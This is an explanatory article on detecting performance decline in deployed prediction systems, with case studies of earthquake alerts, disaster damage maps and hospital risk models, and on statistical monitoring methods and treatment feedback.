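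The forecasts came from triple exponential smoothing, which keeps running averages of the level of attendance, its trend and the effect of the season. Each new count moves these averages towards it. In a simplified version, suppose the newest month gets a weight of 0.3 and attendance drops from 5,000 to 3,000 and stays there. The forecast is too high by 2,000 in the first month, 1,400 in the second and 980 in the third. It corrects itself without anyone diagnosing the cause, but the weights limit how fast. The seasonal average can also cause errors a year later, because an unusually quiet April 2020 lowers the forecast for April 2021.

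Demand also moved in different directions in different places, so a service could not simply have borrowed another country's correction. While patients with minor injuries stayed away in Southampton, ambulance activations in Saudi Arabia for problems other than COVID-19 jumped by an estimated 19% at the start of March 2020 (95% confidence interval 6% to 33%), according to *A Retrospective Analysis of Nearly 3,000,000 Non-COVID-19 Mid- and High-Priority Ambulance Activations*. In the Swiss canton of Vaud, lockdowns and quarantines affected ambulance demand, as did COVID-19 itself (Vuilleumier, Spichiger and colleagues, 2023).

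A daily forecast can reveal such a change quickly if it gives a range for the number of calls. Monks, Harper and colleagues (2023), in *Forecasting the daily demand for emergency medical ambulances in England and Wales*, judged 15 methods partly by how often the actual number of calls fell within the predicted range. A good 95% range should miss on one day in 20. If days were independent, three misses in a row would happen by chance in about one in 8,000 three-day periods, so they would strongly suggest that behaviour had changed. A monthly forecast would not reveal a five-day heatwave in time, because the heatwave would be over before its extra calls entered the average.

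### The earthquake alerts in Türkiye

Google's Android Earthquake Alerts is a different kind of system because it makes its most important predictions a few times a year at most. Stogaitis (2025) explains in *Android Earthquake Alerts* that a phone lying still can sense an earthquake's fast, weaker waves, which arrive first. Google's servers combine these signals from many phones, estimate the earthquake's location and magnitude, and try to warn people before the slower, destructive waves arrive. A "BeAware" alert is for light shaking. A "TakeAction" alert, for stronger shaking, fills the screen and sounds a loud alarm even if the phone is silenced.

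At 04:17 on 6 February 2023, a magnitude 7.8 earthquake struck south-east Türkiye, and one of magnitude 7.5 followed later that day. More than 55,000 people died. Google's Android earthquake alert system estimated the first earthquake's magnitude at 4.5 after 7.1 seconds, and its estimate never rose above 4.9, according to Neowin's *Google's Android earthquake alerts missed key warnings in Turkey's deadly quakes*. The magnitude scale is logarithmic, so a magnitude 7.8 earthquake releases roughly 22,000 times as much energy as one of 4.9.

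The BBC's *Google failed to warn 10 million of Turkey earthquake severity* reports the number of alerts. Google's researchers later changed the algorithm and simulated the first earthquake again.

| | 7.8 earthquake, live | 7.8 earthquake, simulated later | 7.5 earthquake, live |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimated magnitude reached | 4.9 | 7.4 | 6.3 |
| TakeAction alerts | 469 | 10 million | 8,158 |
| BeAware alerts | about 500,000 | 67 million | just under 4 million |

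The earthquake in Türkiye was far larger than those the system usually handled, but the phones that night were much the same as the night before, so this was not drift. The algorithm tracked an earthquake for only 10 seconds, and a fault can go on breaking for much longer. Mostafa Mousavi, a Harvard seismologist who works on the system, told Simon (2026) that an earthquake's final magnitude is hard to estimate until the fault stops breaking (*The smartphone system that detected seismic activity and saved lives in Venezuela*). Noisy phones that triggered late made the estimate worse.

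Google extended the tracking to 30 seconds and selected phones more strictly. It also stopped BeAware alerts from making phones vibrate, so that the phones could keep measuring ground motion. The revised algorithm still estimated the simulated earthquake's magnitude at only 4.6 after 6.3 seconds and took 24 seconds to reach 7.4. Waiting for a better estimate uses up the warning time of the people closest to the fault.

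The system's usual performance figures could not have revealed this weakness. The median error of its first magnitude estimates fell from 0.50 to 0.25 over three years, according to Stogaitis. But Stogaitis, Cho and colleagues (2025) report in *Global earthquake detection and warning using Android phones* that the system detected an average of 312 earthquakes a month, so one very large error barely affects the median. In Google's user survey, 85% of respondents called their alert very helpful, but Google surveys only people who received one. Most of the ten million people in Türkiye who should have had a TakeAction alert received no alert of any kind, so they were not surveyed.

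Google's researchers did not publish the details of what had happened until 2025. BBC reporters spent months in the affected area and found nobody who had received a TakeAction alert before the first earthquake. Google told them in 2023 that the system had "performed well".

The engineers had revised the algorithm with that earthquake in mind, so the simulation was not an independent test either. A better test came in June 2026, when earthquakes of magnitude 7.2 and 7.5 struck Venezuela about 39 seconds apart. Google sent its first warnings about nine seconds after the first earthquake began and treated the overlapping waves as one large event, according to The Next Web's *Google earthquake alerts warned 11.4M before Venezuela's quakes* (2026). Of 11.4 million alerts, nearly 1.4 million were TakeAction alerts. Some phones showed an estimated magnitude of 6.2 (screenshots in The Week's *Can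 Google predict earthquakes?* (2026)), but the system no longer mistook a very large earthquake for a small one.

It is less clear how much the alerts helped. The earthquakes had killed at least 2,295 people by 3 July, according to EMSC's *Mw 7.2 and Mw 7.5 VENEZUELA on June 24th 2026* (2026). Simon writes that the alerts saved "perhaps several hundred people", while The Next Web considered it too soon to tell. In Harvard EPS's *When the Earth shook, phones saved lives* (2026), Mousavi points to user surveys, comments and videos in which the alarm sounds 20 or 30 seconds before the shaking. Such videos are good evidence that warnings arrived in time, but they don't show how many of the people warned would otherwise have died.

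### Damage maps after hurricanes

Responders almost always use damage-mapping models on a disaster that was not in the training data. In *Advancing All-Weather Building Damage Mapping to the Instance Level*, Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026) organised a competition to measure how much this matters. Teams trained models on 14 past disasters, using ordinary satellite images taken before each event and radar images taken after it. Radar works through cloud and at night. The organisers then tested the models on a 2025 wildfire in California and a 2025 hurricane in Jamaica.

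The score, from 0 to 1, measured how well a model found each building, traced its outline and classified it as intact, damaged or destroyed. The model that did best on new images of familiar disasters scored 0.513 on those images but 0.069 on the two unseen disasters. A different team had the best score on the unseen disasters, 0.182. Across teams, the rank correlation between the two tests was only 0.35, so an agency that chose a model by its results on past disasters could easily have picked a poor one for the next.

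Several things had changed at once. The wildfire destroyed 65% of the buildings, while the hurricane left 55% damaged but still standing. The images also had different pixel values from those in training. *Revisiting the Task of Building Damage Assessment by Satellite Imaging* (Cioppa, Blua and colleagues, 2026), a review of the field, describes generalising to unseen events and regions as still an open problem.

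Results from real use look much better. UN Global Pulse describes a model that the UN's satellite centre has used since late 2025. After Hurricane Melissa hit Jamaica in October 2025, the model scored more than 385,000 buildings, and its results had an r² of 0.84 to 0.94 against analysts' maps, where 1 means perfect agreement. This was probably the same hurricane as in the competition, but the two figures measure different things. The UN compared the density of damage across an area, so mistakes about individual buildings can cancel out, and the comparison allowed for the model's focus on severe damage. The software also lets analysts fine-tune the model on buildings from the current disaster.

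A model can also match analysts' assessments and still be wrong. *Now you see it, Now you don't* (2025) compared damage labels people assigned from satellite and drone images of the same buildings. The labels differed for 29% to 36% of buildings, and the satellite labels tended to understate the damage. If analysts and a model both work from satellite images, they can miss the same damaged buildings.

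Drones take sharper pictures but have brought other problems. *Deploying Rapid Damage Assessments from sUAS Imagery for Disaster Response* (Manzini, Perali and Murphy, 2025) describes a drone-image model trained on six disasters and tested on four others. Its F1 score, averaged over five levels of damage, was 0.554, compared with 0.175 for random guessing. During the response to Hurricanes Debby and Helene in Florida in 2024, the model assessed 415 buildings in about 18 minutes, and the researchers checked all the results by hand before passing them on.

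At Dekle Beach, the drone team had shrunk the image to send it over a weak connection, which left it far coarser than the model's training images. After checking the results, the researchers judged them invalid and withheld them. When they later ran the model on the full-resolution image, 82.6% of the labels changed (Manzini, Perali and colleagues, 2025, in *Challenges and Research Directions*). In a separate test, misaligned building outlines changed 39.1% of labels. Both figures measure disagreement between two runs, not error, and they probably come from only 46 buildings. The emergency response itself had changed the model's input, so the failure had little to do with the hurricane being unfamiliar. The same could happen at any disaster with poor connections.

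### Too few events for a statistical alarm

The Copenhagen model processed about 70 confirmed cardiac arrests a month, and a national registry supplied the labels. That is enough data to detect a large fall in sensitivity within months. Large earthquakes and hurricanes produce far fewer cases.

A warning system that seriously fails in 26% of large earthquakes still has about a 5% chance of handling ten in a row without a serious failure (0.74¹⁰ ≈ 0.05). Ten successes in a row therefore rule out only failure rates above about 26%, at 95% confidence. Ruling out rates above 5% with the same confidence would take 59 successes in a row. At one large earthquake a year, that would take 59 years, and the phones and the algorithm would change many times in that period. *Android's Earthquake Alerts System is getting smarter* (Kerns, 2026) reports that Google extended the alerts from 98 to more than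 200 countries and regions in October 2026. Many places now depend on a system with no local record of alerts, which makes its reliability there even harder to establish.

The 385,000 buildings in Jamaica can give a precise figure for Hurricane Melissa, but they all come from one hurricane. Small tests within an event can also mislead. In *The Potential of Copernicus Satellites for Disaster Response* (2025), performance on a Guatemalan volcano, which had a test set of only five image patches, rose when the training data excluded the surrounding area, although performance generally fell for other disasters.

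Engineers have to test an earthquake warning algorithm before the earthquake happens, for instance on recordings of large earthquakes they did not use to tune it. Damage maps leave more time, so analysts can label a random sample of buildings from the new disaster. Even 100 labeled buildings would be enough to estimate the model's accuracy there to within about 10 percentage points.

The sample has to include places the model marked as undamaged. When responders in Florida used a road-damage model during Hurricanes Debby and Helene, they immediately inspected the roads it flagged but largely ignored those it labelled clear, according to *A Benchmark Dataset for Spatially Aligned Road Damage Assessment* (2025). Their inspections could reveal false alarms, but a blocked road that the model had labelled clear would probably have been found only when someone tried to use it.

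## How is a fall in performance detected once outcomes are known?

The most direct way to find out whether a model has become worse is to wait for each patient's outcome and compare it with the prediction. As the record of correct and incorrect predictions grows, someone at the hospital has to decide when a run of errors is more than chance. Statistical methods for deciding this range from a monthly chart that staff can read by eye to tests that limit false alarms however often staff check the results.

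### Control charts

A control chart plots a measure, such as a model's monthly AUROC, against an upper and a lower limit. The limits mark how far the measure normally varies by chance, so a point outside them suggests that something has changed.

*Detecting changes in the performance of a clinical machine learning tool* (Schinkel, Boerman and colleagues, 2023) used such charts in the emergency departments of Amsterdam UMC. The paper's model predicts whether a blood culture, a test for bacteria in the blood, will be positive, so that doctors can avoid ordering cultures that are unlikely to find anything. It ran inside the hospital's record system from October 2021 to September 2022, but doctors could not see its output. Once at least a fifth of the required vital signs and a fifth of the laboratory results were available, it returned a new probability every 20 minutes. The team kept the final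 prediction and the culture result from each of 3,035 visits.

Each month they calculated the AUROC, the Brier score and a third measure that summarises the trade-off between sensitivity and positive predictive value. They plotted each measure on two charts, one showing the monthly values and the other showing the moving range, which is the difference between one month and the next. In the usual version of this method, the limits for the monthly values are 2.66 times the average moving range above and below the mean, or about three standard deviations if the months differ only by chance.

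The AUROC averaged 0.78 and varied between 0.68 and 0.86. All three measures stayed within their limits, so the charts showed no loss of performance, although 328 of the patients had COVID-19 and the training data had included no such patients. Another chart showed that the share of these patients admitted to hospital fell over the year by more than chance would explain. The team attributed this largely to changing COVID-19 rules and treatment.

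The monthly checks could easily have missed a moderate loss in performance, however. About 13.4% of the cultures were positive, or roughly 34 a month. With so few, chance alone moves the monthly AUROC by about 0.05, which puts the lower limit near 0.63. If the true AUROC had dropped to 0.70, each month would have had only about a one in ten chance of falling below that limit. The limits were also calculated from the same twelve months they were used to check, so a model that had been worse from the first day would have stayed inside them. The comparison with earlier tests, where the AUROC was between 0.75 and 0.81, is better evidence that the model was not worse from the start.

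Schinkel and colleagues also took the stable Brier score of 0.10 as a sign of good calibration. But a model that gave every patient the same 13.4% risk would have scored 0.116, so 0.10 is weak evidence of good calibration.

### Adding up the evidence with a CUSUM chart

A monthly chart of this kind evaluates each point mostly on its own, so a model can be slightly worse for many months without triggering a signal. The cumulative sum (CUSUM) chart, which the statistician E. S. Page introduced in 1954, carries the evidence forward from one patient to the next.

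In the hypothetical emergency department, the model normally misses 10% of critical patients, and staff want to know if that rises to 20%. They start with S = 0 and update it each time they learn the outcome of another critical patient:

S = max(0, previous S + log-likelihood ratio).

The log-likelihood ratio is the natural logarithm of the result's probability at the 20% miss rate divided by its probability at the 10% rate. A missed patient is twice as probable at the higher rate, so each miss adds ln(0.20 ÷ 0.10) = 0.693. A patient the model catches is slightly less probable at the higher rate, so each catch adds ln(0.80 ÷ 0.90) = −0.118, and about six catches cancel one miss.

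One bad day with ten critical patients could look like this:

| Critical patient | Result | Change | S |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Caught | −0.118 | 0 |
| 2 | Missed | +0.693 | 0.693 |
| 3 | Caught | −0.118 | 0.575 |
| 4 | Caught | −0.118 | 0.458 |
| 5 | Caught | −0.118 | 0.340 |
| 6 | Missed | +0.693 | 1.033 |
| 7 | Missed | +0.693 | 1.726 |
| 8 | Caught | −0.118 | 1.608 |
| 9 | Missed | +0.693 | 2.301 |
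| 10 | Caught | −0.118 | 2.184 |

With an alarm limit of 2, the chart would raise an alarm at the ninth patient. But a model that still missed only 10% of critical patients would miss four or more out of ten on about one day in 80, so a real chart would need a higher limit. Raising the limit makes false alarms rarer but delays true ones on average.

The zero in the formula stops a long good period from hiding a later decline. Without it, a year at the normal miss rate would lower S to about −134. If the miss rate then doubled, S would take about ten months just to return to zero.

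The chart depends on the two miss rates that staff choose. If they choose 10% and 20%, S rises on average only when the true miss rate is above about 14.5%. If the rate settled at 13%, the chart would seldom raise an alarm, and only after a chance run of misses. The starting rate may also be wrong. If a hospital tested its model on 100 critical patients and counted 10 misses, the model's true miss rate could be between about 5% and 18%.

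### Tracking calibration with adaptive windows

Counting missed patients measures performance at only one threshold. Where the predicted probabilities themselves matter, as in the Perth bed forecasts, staff also have to monitor calibration.

Davis, Dorn and colleagues (2025), in *Emerging algorithmic bias*, used the records of 1.74 million operations at US Department of Veterans Affairs facilities. They trained models on operations from 2013 to predict death, unplanned readmission and pneumonia within 30 days, then tracked the models' performance every quarter from 2014 to 2023, both unchanged and with automatic updates.

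Their method has two parts. The first is a calibration curve that converts each prediction into the risk currently observed among patients with similar predictions. After each outcome, an algorithm moves the curve slightly towards that result, so recent patients count for more than earlier ones. If the model predicts a 10% risk and the curve now gives 7%, the calibration error for that patient is three percentage points.

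The second part, an algorithm called Adwin (for "adaptive windowing"), looks for a rise in these errors. It keeps a window of recent errors and compares the older and newer parts at every possible dividing point. *One or two things we know about concept drift*, a survey of detection methods, explains that the dividing point with the largest difference, adjusted for variance, is also the estimate of when the drift happened. Suppose the average error was 0.01 for the first 600 patients in the window and 0.04 for the last 300. If that difference is unlikely to be due to chance, the algorithm raises an alarm and returns the last 300 patients as a sample of current conditions. Davis and colleagues used a version that responds only when calibration gets worse, and they recalibrated the model on the returned patients.

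A fixed-length window is simpler but can respond more slowly. *Development and validation of self-monitoring auto-updating prognostic models of survival*, a study of COVID-19 patients in New York, checked calibration on the latest 2,000 patients and moved the window forward 500 patients at a time. If conditions changed suddenly just after one check, three quarters of the patients in the next check would still come from before the change.

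In the Veterans Affairs data, the adaptive method led to two recalibrations of the mortality model, four of the pneumonia model and six of the readmission model. All three models needed one in 2014, the first year after training. Recalibration kept the predicted risks of death and pneumonia close to the observed rates, but it did not restore those two models' accuracy (the share of patients they classified correctly). It restored both calibration and accuracy in the readmission model, although that model's sensitivity ended up below its original level. The study was retrospective, so no hospital acted on the alarms. Nobody knows exactly when drift began in those records, so the recalibration dates do not show how quickly the method detected it.

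### Why repeated tests cause false alarms

A hospital might run an ordinary significance test every week to compare the model's current error rate with its original one. At the usual 5% level, each test has a 5% chance of a false alarm when nothing has changed. If each test uses only that week's patients, the chance of at least one false alarm in a year is 1 − 0.95⁵², or 93%.

False alarms accumulate more slowly when each week's test uses all the data since launch, because each result overlaps heavily with the last, but they still accumulate. Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021) demonstrated this in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, using simulated data in which the true rate was always 60%. They used an ordinary lower confidence bound that should wrongly exceed the true rate 10% of the time, and when calculated once, it did so about that often. When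 they recalculated it as new data arrived, the share of sequences in which it had been wrong at least once soon passed 10% and kept rising.

One remedy is to divide the permitted 10% chance of a false alarm among all the looks, with a smaller share for each later look. Under one such scheme, the tenth look gets only 0.06%. The hospital would then need very strong evidence to raise an alarm, because the correction doesn't account for how much successive looks have in common.

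Users of control charts and CUSUM charts instead accept that false alarms will eventually happen, and choose limits that keep the average time between them acceptably long. This is reasonable when checking an alarm takes an hour, but less so when an alarm leads a hospital to switch the model off.

### Tests that stay valid at every look

Podkopaev and Ramdas propose a test that limits the chance of ever raising a false alarm. Statisticians call such tests "anytime-valid" because the limit holds even if staff check the result after every patient and stop the test whenever they like.

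First, the hospital uses its original test data to calculate an upper confidence bound on the model's original risk, which here means its average error. This allows for the possibility that the model was never quite as good as it seemed. The hospital also chooses a tolerance. As outcomes arrive, software updates a lower confidence bound on the current risk, and the rule is:

raise an alarm if lower bound on current risk > upper bound on original risk + tolerance.

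The lower bound is loose enough that, with a chosen probability, it holds throughout monitoring. If each of the two bounds has a 2.5% chance of being wrong, the chance of a false alarm is at most 5%, however long monitoring continues.

The test is slow because both bounds are cautious. Suppose the model missed 10% of 1,000 critical patients in testing, so that the upper bound on its original miss rate is about 12%. With a tolerance of five percentage points, the lower bound on the current rate has to exceed 17%. If the true rate is now 20%, even an ordinary 95% confidence bound designed for a single look would typically need about 480 critical patients to exceed 17%, and an anytime-valid bound would need more.

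A bound can hold at every look because of a mathematical result about gambling. Timans, Verma and colleagues (2025), in *On Continuous Monitoring of Risk Violations under Unknown Shift*, use it directly, with a fixed limit on the risk. An imaginary gambler starts with a fortune of 1 and bets that the risk exceeds the limit. After each outcome, the fortune is multiplied by

1 + λ(z − ε),

where z is 1 for an error and 0 otherwise, ε is the permitted risk, and λ is a stake that the gambler sets before the outcome is known.

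In the hypothetical department, the permitted miss rate is 15% and the stake is 0.4. Each missed patient multiplies the fortune by 1.34, and each caught patient multiplies it by 0.94. If the true miss rate is exactly 15%, the average multiplier is 0.15 × 1.34 + 0.85 × 0.94 = 1, so the gambler cannot expect to gain. The fortune then has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20, so an alarm set at 20 has at most a 5% chance of ever going off falsely. If the true miss rate is 20%, the fortune tends to grow and eventually passes 20.

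Podkopaev and Ramdas's test can be slow to detect a fall in performance that begins long after monitoring starts. This is because, if the data may drift over time, the test compares the original risk with the average risk since monitoring began. Suppose the model misses 10% of the first 1,000 critical patients and 20% after that. The average miss rate reaches 15% only after another 1,000 critical patients, which takes more than three months at ten a day.

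They describe getting around this by starting a new test at every time point and raising an alarm as soon as any of the tests does. Like the zero in the CUSUM formula, this keeps old successes from diluting new failures. It also replaces the limit on the chance of ever having a false alarm with a minimum average time between false alarms.

In their experiments, Podkopaev and Ramdas used simulated data and deliberately corrupted images. One model classified handwritten digits. Moving the digits within the image looked trivial to a person, but it harmed the model's performance more than any other distortion they tried. Staff who judge by eye which changes matter could similarly overlook a harmful one.

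### New methods from 2025 and 2026

Two recent methods aim to make anytime-valid monitoring more practical. One tries to avoid alarms for harmless changes and to identify the cause of harmful ones. The other tries to use fewer labels.

*WATCH* (Prinster, Han and colleagues, 2025) scores how unusual each new case is, for example by the gap between the predicted and actual values, and ranks that score among those of earlier cases. If nothing has changed, every rank is equally likely, so a gambler who bets on high or low ranks cannot expect to profit. If the gambler's winnings grow, that is evidence of a shift. The standard version of this method, called a conformal test martingale, can raise an alarm even when the change in the mix of patients is harmless.

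WATCH gives more weight to earlier cases that resemble the current ones. In the paper's hypothetical example of a sepsis model, if younger adults start to arrive more often, the method compares them mainly with the younger adults in the earlier data, so no alarm is needed. If the new patients are much older than almost anyone in those data, there are too few similar cases to reweight, and the method should raise an alarm. It should also raise one if a new infection makes children unusually ill, because their risk no longer matches that of similar earlier patients.

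A second martingale, which uses only the inputs, determines when the reweighting begins and helps identify the kind of shift. If both martingales signal a change, the likely cause is a covariate shift too large to correct. If only the main one does, the likely cause is concept drift. This inference would be less reliable for an event like the arrival of COVID-19, which involved both kinds of shift. Both martingales would probably signal a change, and staff could wrongly conclude that only the mix of patients had changed.

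In tests on a US survey of medical spending, WATCH took an average of 116 cases to detect a change in the link between inputs and outcomes, compared with 537 for the test of Podkopaev and Ramdas. It was also at least three times as fast on data about bicycle hire and superconductors. The advantage was much smaller when Prinster and colleagues allowed both methods occasional false alarms, with a set average time between them. WATCH then took 102 cases on the survey data, compared with 111 for the other test, and the two methods performed practically the same on the bicycle data.

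The two methods also test for different things. WATCH tests whether the link between inputs and outcomes has changed at all, without allowing for a small loss of performance. Even a small change that does little harm could eventually trigger an alarm.

Prediction-powered risk monitoring can be used when labels are scarce. In *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026) use a second model to supply "synthetic" labels for cases whose true outcomes are unknown, then correct the result with a few true labels.

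Suppose a second model reviews 1,000 triage decisions and marks 12% as wrong. Clinicians review another 100, chosen at random, and find that 15% are wrong. The second model had marked only 11% of those 100 as wrong, so it underestimates the error rate by about four points. The corrected estimate is 12% + (15% − 11%) = 16%. This method is right on average even if the second model is poor, because the true labels are used to correct its bias. A good second model makes the estimate more precise, but a poor one can add enough noise to slow detection. Zhang and colleagues therefore weight the synthetic labels according to how well they have matched the true ones.

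The combined method raised alarms modestly earlier than a method using only true labels. In an image test with one true label and 15 unlabelled cases at each step, the model's risk passed the permitted level at step 600. The combined method raised an alarm at about step 760, and the label-only method did so at about step 800. A method without any true labels from after deployment raised no alarm during the test. In a test on a language model that answered questions, the risk passed the permitted level at step 280, and the combined method raised an alarm at about step 500 and the label-only method at about step 530. These experiments generally allowed up to a 25% chance of a false alarm, which many hospitals would consider too high. A stricter limit would have lengthened the delays.

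The hardest requirement for hospitals to meet is that the cases with true labels be representative of the rest. The first known outcomes in an emergency department are not a random sample, because a patient who goes to intensive care within an hour gets a label long before one who goes home. To get a representative sample, clinicians would have to choose cases at random and follow them up.

The older methods have much stronger evidence from patients. Schinkel and colleagues ran their control charts on live predictions in emergency departments, and Davis and colleagues tested adaptive windows on past surgical records. Dolin and colleagues cite a study that used CUSUM charts in medical AI, but to track inputs rather than errors. Podkopaev and Ramdas used no clinical data. In the main experiments on WATCH, the closest thing to clinical data was the spending survey, and in those on prediction-powered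 monitoring it was medical exam questions. Neither used the records of patients in care. None of these studies showed that the newer methods would work with the delays and gaps in hospital data.

### Late labels, few cases and hidden groups

All these methods need outcomes, and Dolin and colleagues point out that true labels after deployment are often late, expensive or unavailable. Davis and colleagues had to leave out operations from the last three months of 2023 to allow time for follow-up. A hospital may also never learn that a patient it sent home from the emergency department became critically ill and went to another hospital.

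Late labels can also make a model look better than it is. When the model catches a critical patient, staff usually treat them quickly, and the outcome soon enters the record. A missed patient may wait for hours or return two days later. If staff update a CUSUM chart as each label arrives, it will therefore tend to show the catches before the misses. They can avoid this by giving every patient the same follow-up period and entering results in the order the patients arrived, but then results known early are held back until the period ends. Recorded outcomes may also be misleading once clinicians act on the predictions, because treatment can prevent the event that the model predicted.

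Critical cases are scarce even in a large department. The hypothetical department has ten a day, or about 300 a month, which is far more than the 34 positive cultures a month in Amsterdam. A small hospital with one critical patient a day would need ten times as long as the hypothetical department to collect the same evidence, whatever statistical method it used.

The overall miss rate can also look acceptable while the model fails a particular group. Suppose two of the ten critical patients each day are over 85, and the model's miss rate rises from 10% to 30% among them but stays at 10% for everyone else. The overall miss rate rises only to 14%, just below the 14.5% at which the CUSUM chart starts to climb on average, so the chart might not raise an alarm for a very long time. A separate chart for patients over 85 would climb by about 0.25 a day.

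Davis and colleagues found such differences in the Veterans Affairs data, where women had about 9% of the operations. In the models they left unchanged, the gap in accuracy between men and women widened for all three outcomes. For pneumonia, accuracy fell for both Black and White patients, but more for Black patients. Recalibrating the model on the whole population improved its accuracy for both groups but did not close the gap.

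The effects also depended on the measure. The pneumonia model's calibration stayed stable for women and worsened for men, which narrowed the calibration gap between them. Recalibration then helped men more than women, leaving a larger gap in the later years than there would have been without the update. The study was exploratory and made many comparisons, so any single trend could be due to chance, but it does show that a hospital cannot assume an update for the average patient will help every group equally.

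Monitoring every group separately makes false alarms more likely. If a hospital ran 20 independent tests, each with a 5% chance of ever raising a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm would be 64%. Dolin and colleagues recommend statistical procedures that control false alarms across many monitors. These procedures make each test stricter, so an alarm for a small group with few critical patients requires even more evidence.

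## Why can outcomes mislead once clinicians act on the model?

A warning model estimates what will happen to a patient without intervention, and hospitals use it so that clinicians can intervene. If the treatment works, the predicted event never happens, and the record shows an alert but no event. This distortion of recorded outcomes is called treatment feedback. It can make a good model appear to fail, and a related effect can hide a real decline in performance.

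### How a working model can appear to fail

Suppose 100 of 1,000 patients set off an alert. Without treatment, 40 of those 100 would deteriorate, and so would 10 of the other 900. Staff treat everyone with an alert, and the treatment prevents 20 of the 40 deteriorations.

| | Without treatment | In the record |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged patients who deteriorate | 40 of 100 | 20 of 100 |
| Other patients who deteriorate | 10 of 900 | 10 of 900 |
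| Positive predictive value (precision) | 40% | 20% |
| Sensitivity | 80% | 67% |
| Specificity | 94% | 92% |

Neither the model nor the patients have changed. Better treatment would lower the measured precision even further, to 10% if it prevented three quarters of the events.

This could set off the CUSUM chart in the hypothetical emergency department, where the model normally catches nine of the day's ten critical patients. If treatment prevents half of those nine events, the record contains an average of 4.5 caught patients and one missed patient a day, a miss rate of 18%. The chart starts to climb when the miss rate passes about 14.5%, so it would eventually raise an alarm about a model that performs as well as it did in tests before launch.

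Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues (2025) describe the same pattern in *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models*. Their example is a model that predicts dangerously low blood pressure in patients with sepsis. Clinicians respond to a warning with fluids and a steroid, the patient's blood pressure holds, and the model seems to have overestimated the risk. They warn that the models whose warnings lead to the most successful treatment could have the lowest measured accuracy, and that clinicians might then stop trusting them.

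Clinicians act on such warnings. *Monitoring machine learning (ML)-based risk prediction algorithms* (Feng, Gossmann and colleagues, 2022) cites studies that found that alerts from TREWS, a sepsis model, led to earlier antibiotics and that deaths and organ failure fell.

*Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools* (Ansari, Baur and Admon, 2026) simulated how large the distortion could become by altering patient records for a published hospital model. When the model flagged a patient who had received no intervention, the simulation added one with a chosen probability. If that patient had gone on to have the adverse outcome, the simulation erased it with a second chosen probability. As both probabilities approached 1, the AUROC fell from 0.86 to 0.24, although every prediction stayed the same. The result was worse than chance because most of the events left in the record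 belonged to patients with low scores. Real treatments are never that reliable, so 0.24 is an extreme case. The results first appeared in *NEJM AI* in 2025.

The problem arises only if treatment can change the label. In the Copenhagen trial, dispatchers could not undo a cardiac arrest that had already happened, so a correct alert still counted as correct. Deterioration, admission to intensive care and death usually come after the prediction, and treatment can affect them all. *Auditor models to suppress poor artificial intelligence predictions*, a simulation study of emergency triage, notes that a patient with a severe triage score may do well because of rapid care. The study's software was therefore allowed only to raise a patient's urgency.

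### How a failing model can appear to work

When clinicians catch patients the model misses, outcome data can hide a decline in the model's performance. Suppose the model in the first example starts to miss 20 of the 50 patients who would deteriorate, instead of 10. The extra ten look unwell, so nurses notice them without an alert and treat them in time to prevent the event. The record still shows ten missed patients. The model's true sensitivity has fallen from 80% to 60%, but its measured sensitivity only from 67% to 60%. Nurses can protect these patients only when they have time to check on them, so the decline might first become visible on a very busy night.

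A prediction can also help cause the outcome it predicts. Balcarcel and colleagues give the example of a hospital that offers ECMO, a machine that takes over the work of the lungs, only to patients with a predicted survival of at least 10%. A patient with severe lung failure after a stem-cell transplant has a predicted survival of 9%, is refused ECMO and dies. When the hospital retrains the model on such deaths, the prediction for similar patients drops to 0%. Even if ECMO improves, the model's data will never show that these patients could now survive.

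The example is invented, but this kind of missing evidence is common. *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes* (Shen, 2026) covers 2,497 patients after cardiac arrest. For 1,429 of them, decisions such as withdrawing life support made it impossible to know whether they would have recovered. If a hospital counted those deaths as ordinary outcomes, a model that was too pessimistic about these patients would appear to be right.

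### When models learn from treated patients

Retraining a model that only appears to have decayed can make it worse. The flagged patients in the first example had a 40% risk without treatment, but their recorded rate was 20%, so a retrained model would learn the lower figure. If the alert threshold were 30%, these patients would no longer trigger alerts. Without the treatment those alerts had prompted, 40 of them would deteriorate instead of 20.

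Akhil Vaid and colleagues simulated this process in an October 2023 study in *Annals of Internal Medicine*. Mount Sinai's *What Is the Impact of Predictive AI in the Health Care Setting?* reports that they used 130,000 critical care admissions at the Mount Sinai system in New York and Beth Israel Deaconess in Boston. The models predicted death or acute kidney injury in the first five days of intensive care. ACP Internist's *AI predictive models shown to be potentially unreliable over time* gives the results.

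| Scenario | Effect |
|---|---|
| Hospital uses a mortality model, then retrains it once | The model loses 9% to 39% of its specificity |
| Hospital uses a kidney injury model, then builds a mortality model | The mortality model loses 8% to 15% of its specificity |
| Hospital uses both models at once | Each reduces the other's effective accuracy by 1% to 28% |

In the second scenario, preventing kidney injury also prevents some deaths, so the first model changes the data that developers use to build the second. Developers may not know this unless someone recorded which patients the first model affected. Vaid's team recommended keeping such records and testing each updating strategy in a simulation at each site before using it. The team's figures also come from simulated care, so they depend on assumptions about how clinicians respond and how well treatment works.

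Developers in Scotland faced this problem when replacing a score for the risk of emergency admission. Family doctors could already see the existing score and might act on it, which could affect the data for its replacement (*Development and assessment of a machine learning tool for predicting emergency admission*).

### Withholding some of the warnings

The simplest way to get undistorted outcomes is to hide the model's output for a random sample of patients. The model still scores them, but staff treat them as they would without it. This requires few statistical assumptions, though it does assume that what staff learn from other patients' alerts doesn't change how they treat this group. Ansari and colleagues, who describe the method as a perpetual or recurring randomised trial, object that once a model is part of normal care, patients without its warnings may be at greater risk or receive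 less than their fair share of staff time.

In the hypothetical department, hiding the model's output for 10% of patients would place one critical patient a day in the hidden group. The model would have flagged about nine in ten of these critical patients, and treatment would have prevented the event in half of those flagged. Hiding the output therefore leads to up to 0.45 preventable events per critical patient, or fewer if nurses notice the danger themselves. Collecting 480 critical patients, roughly what the cautious test in the previous section needed, would take about 16 months and lead to up to 200 or so preventable events. Hiding the output for only 5% of patients would halve the daily harm but double the time, so the total harm would stay the same.

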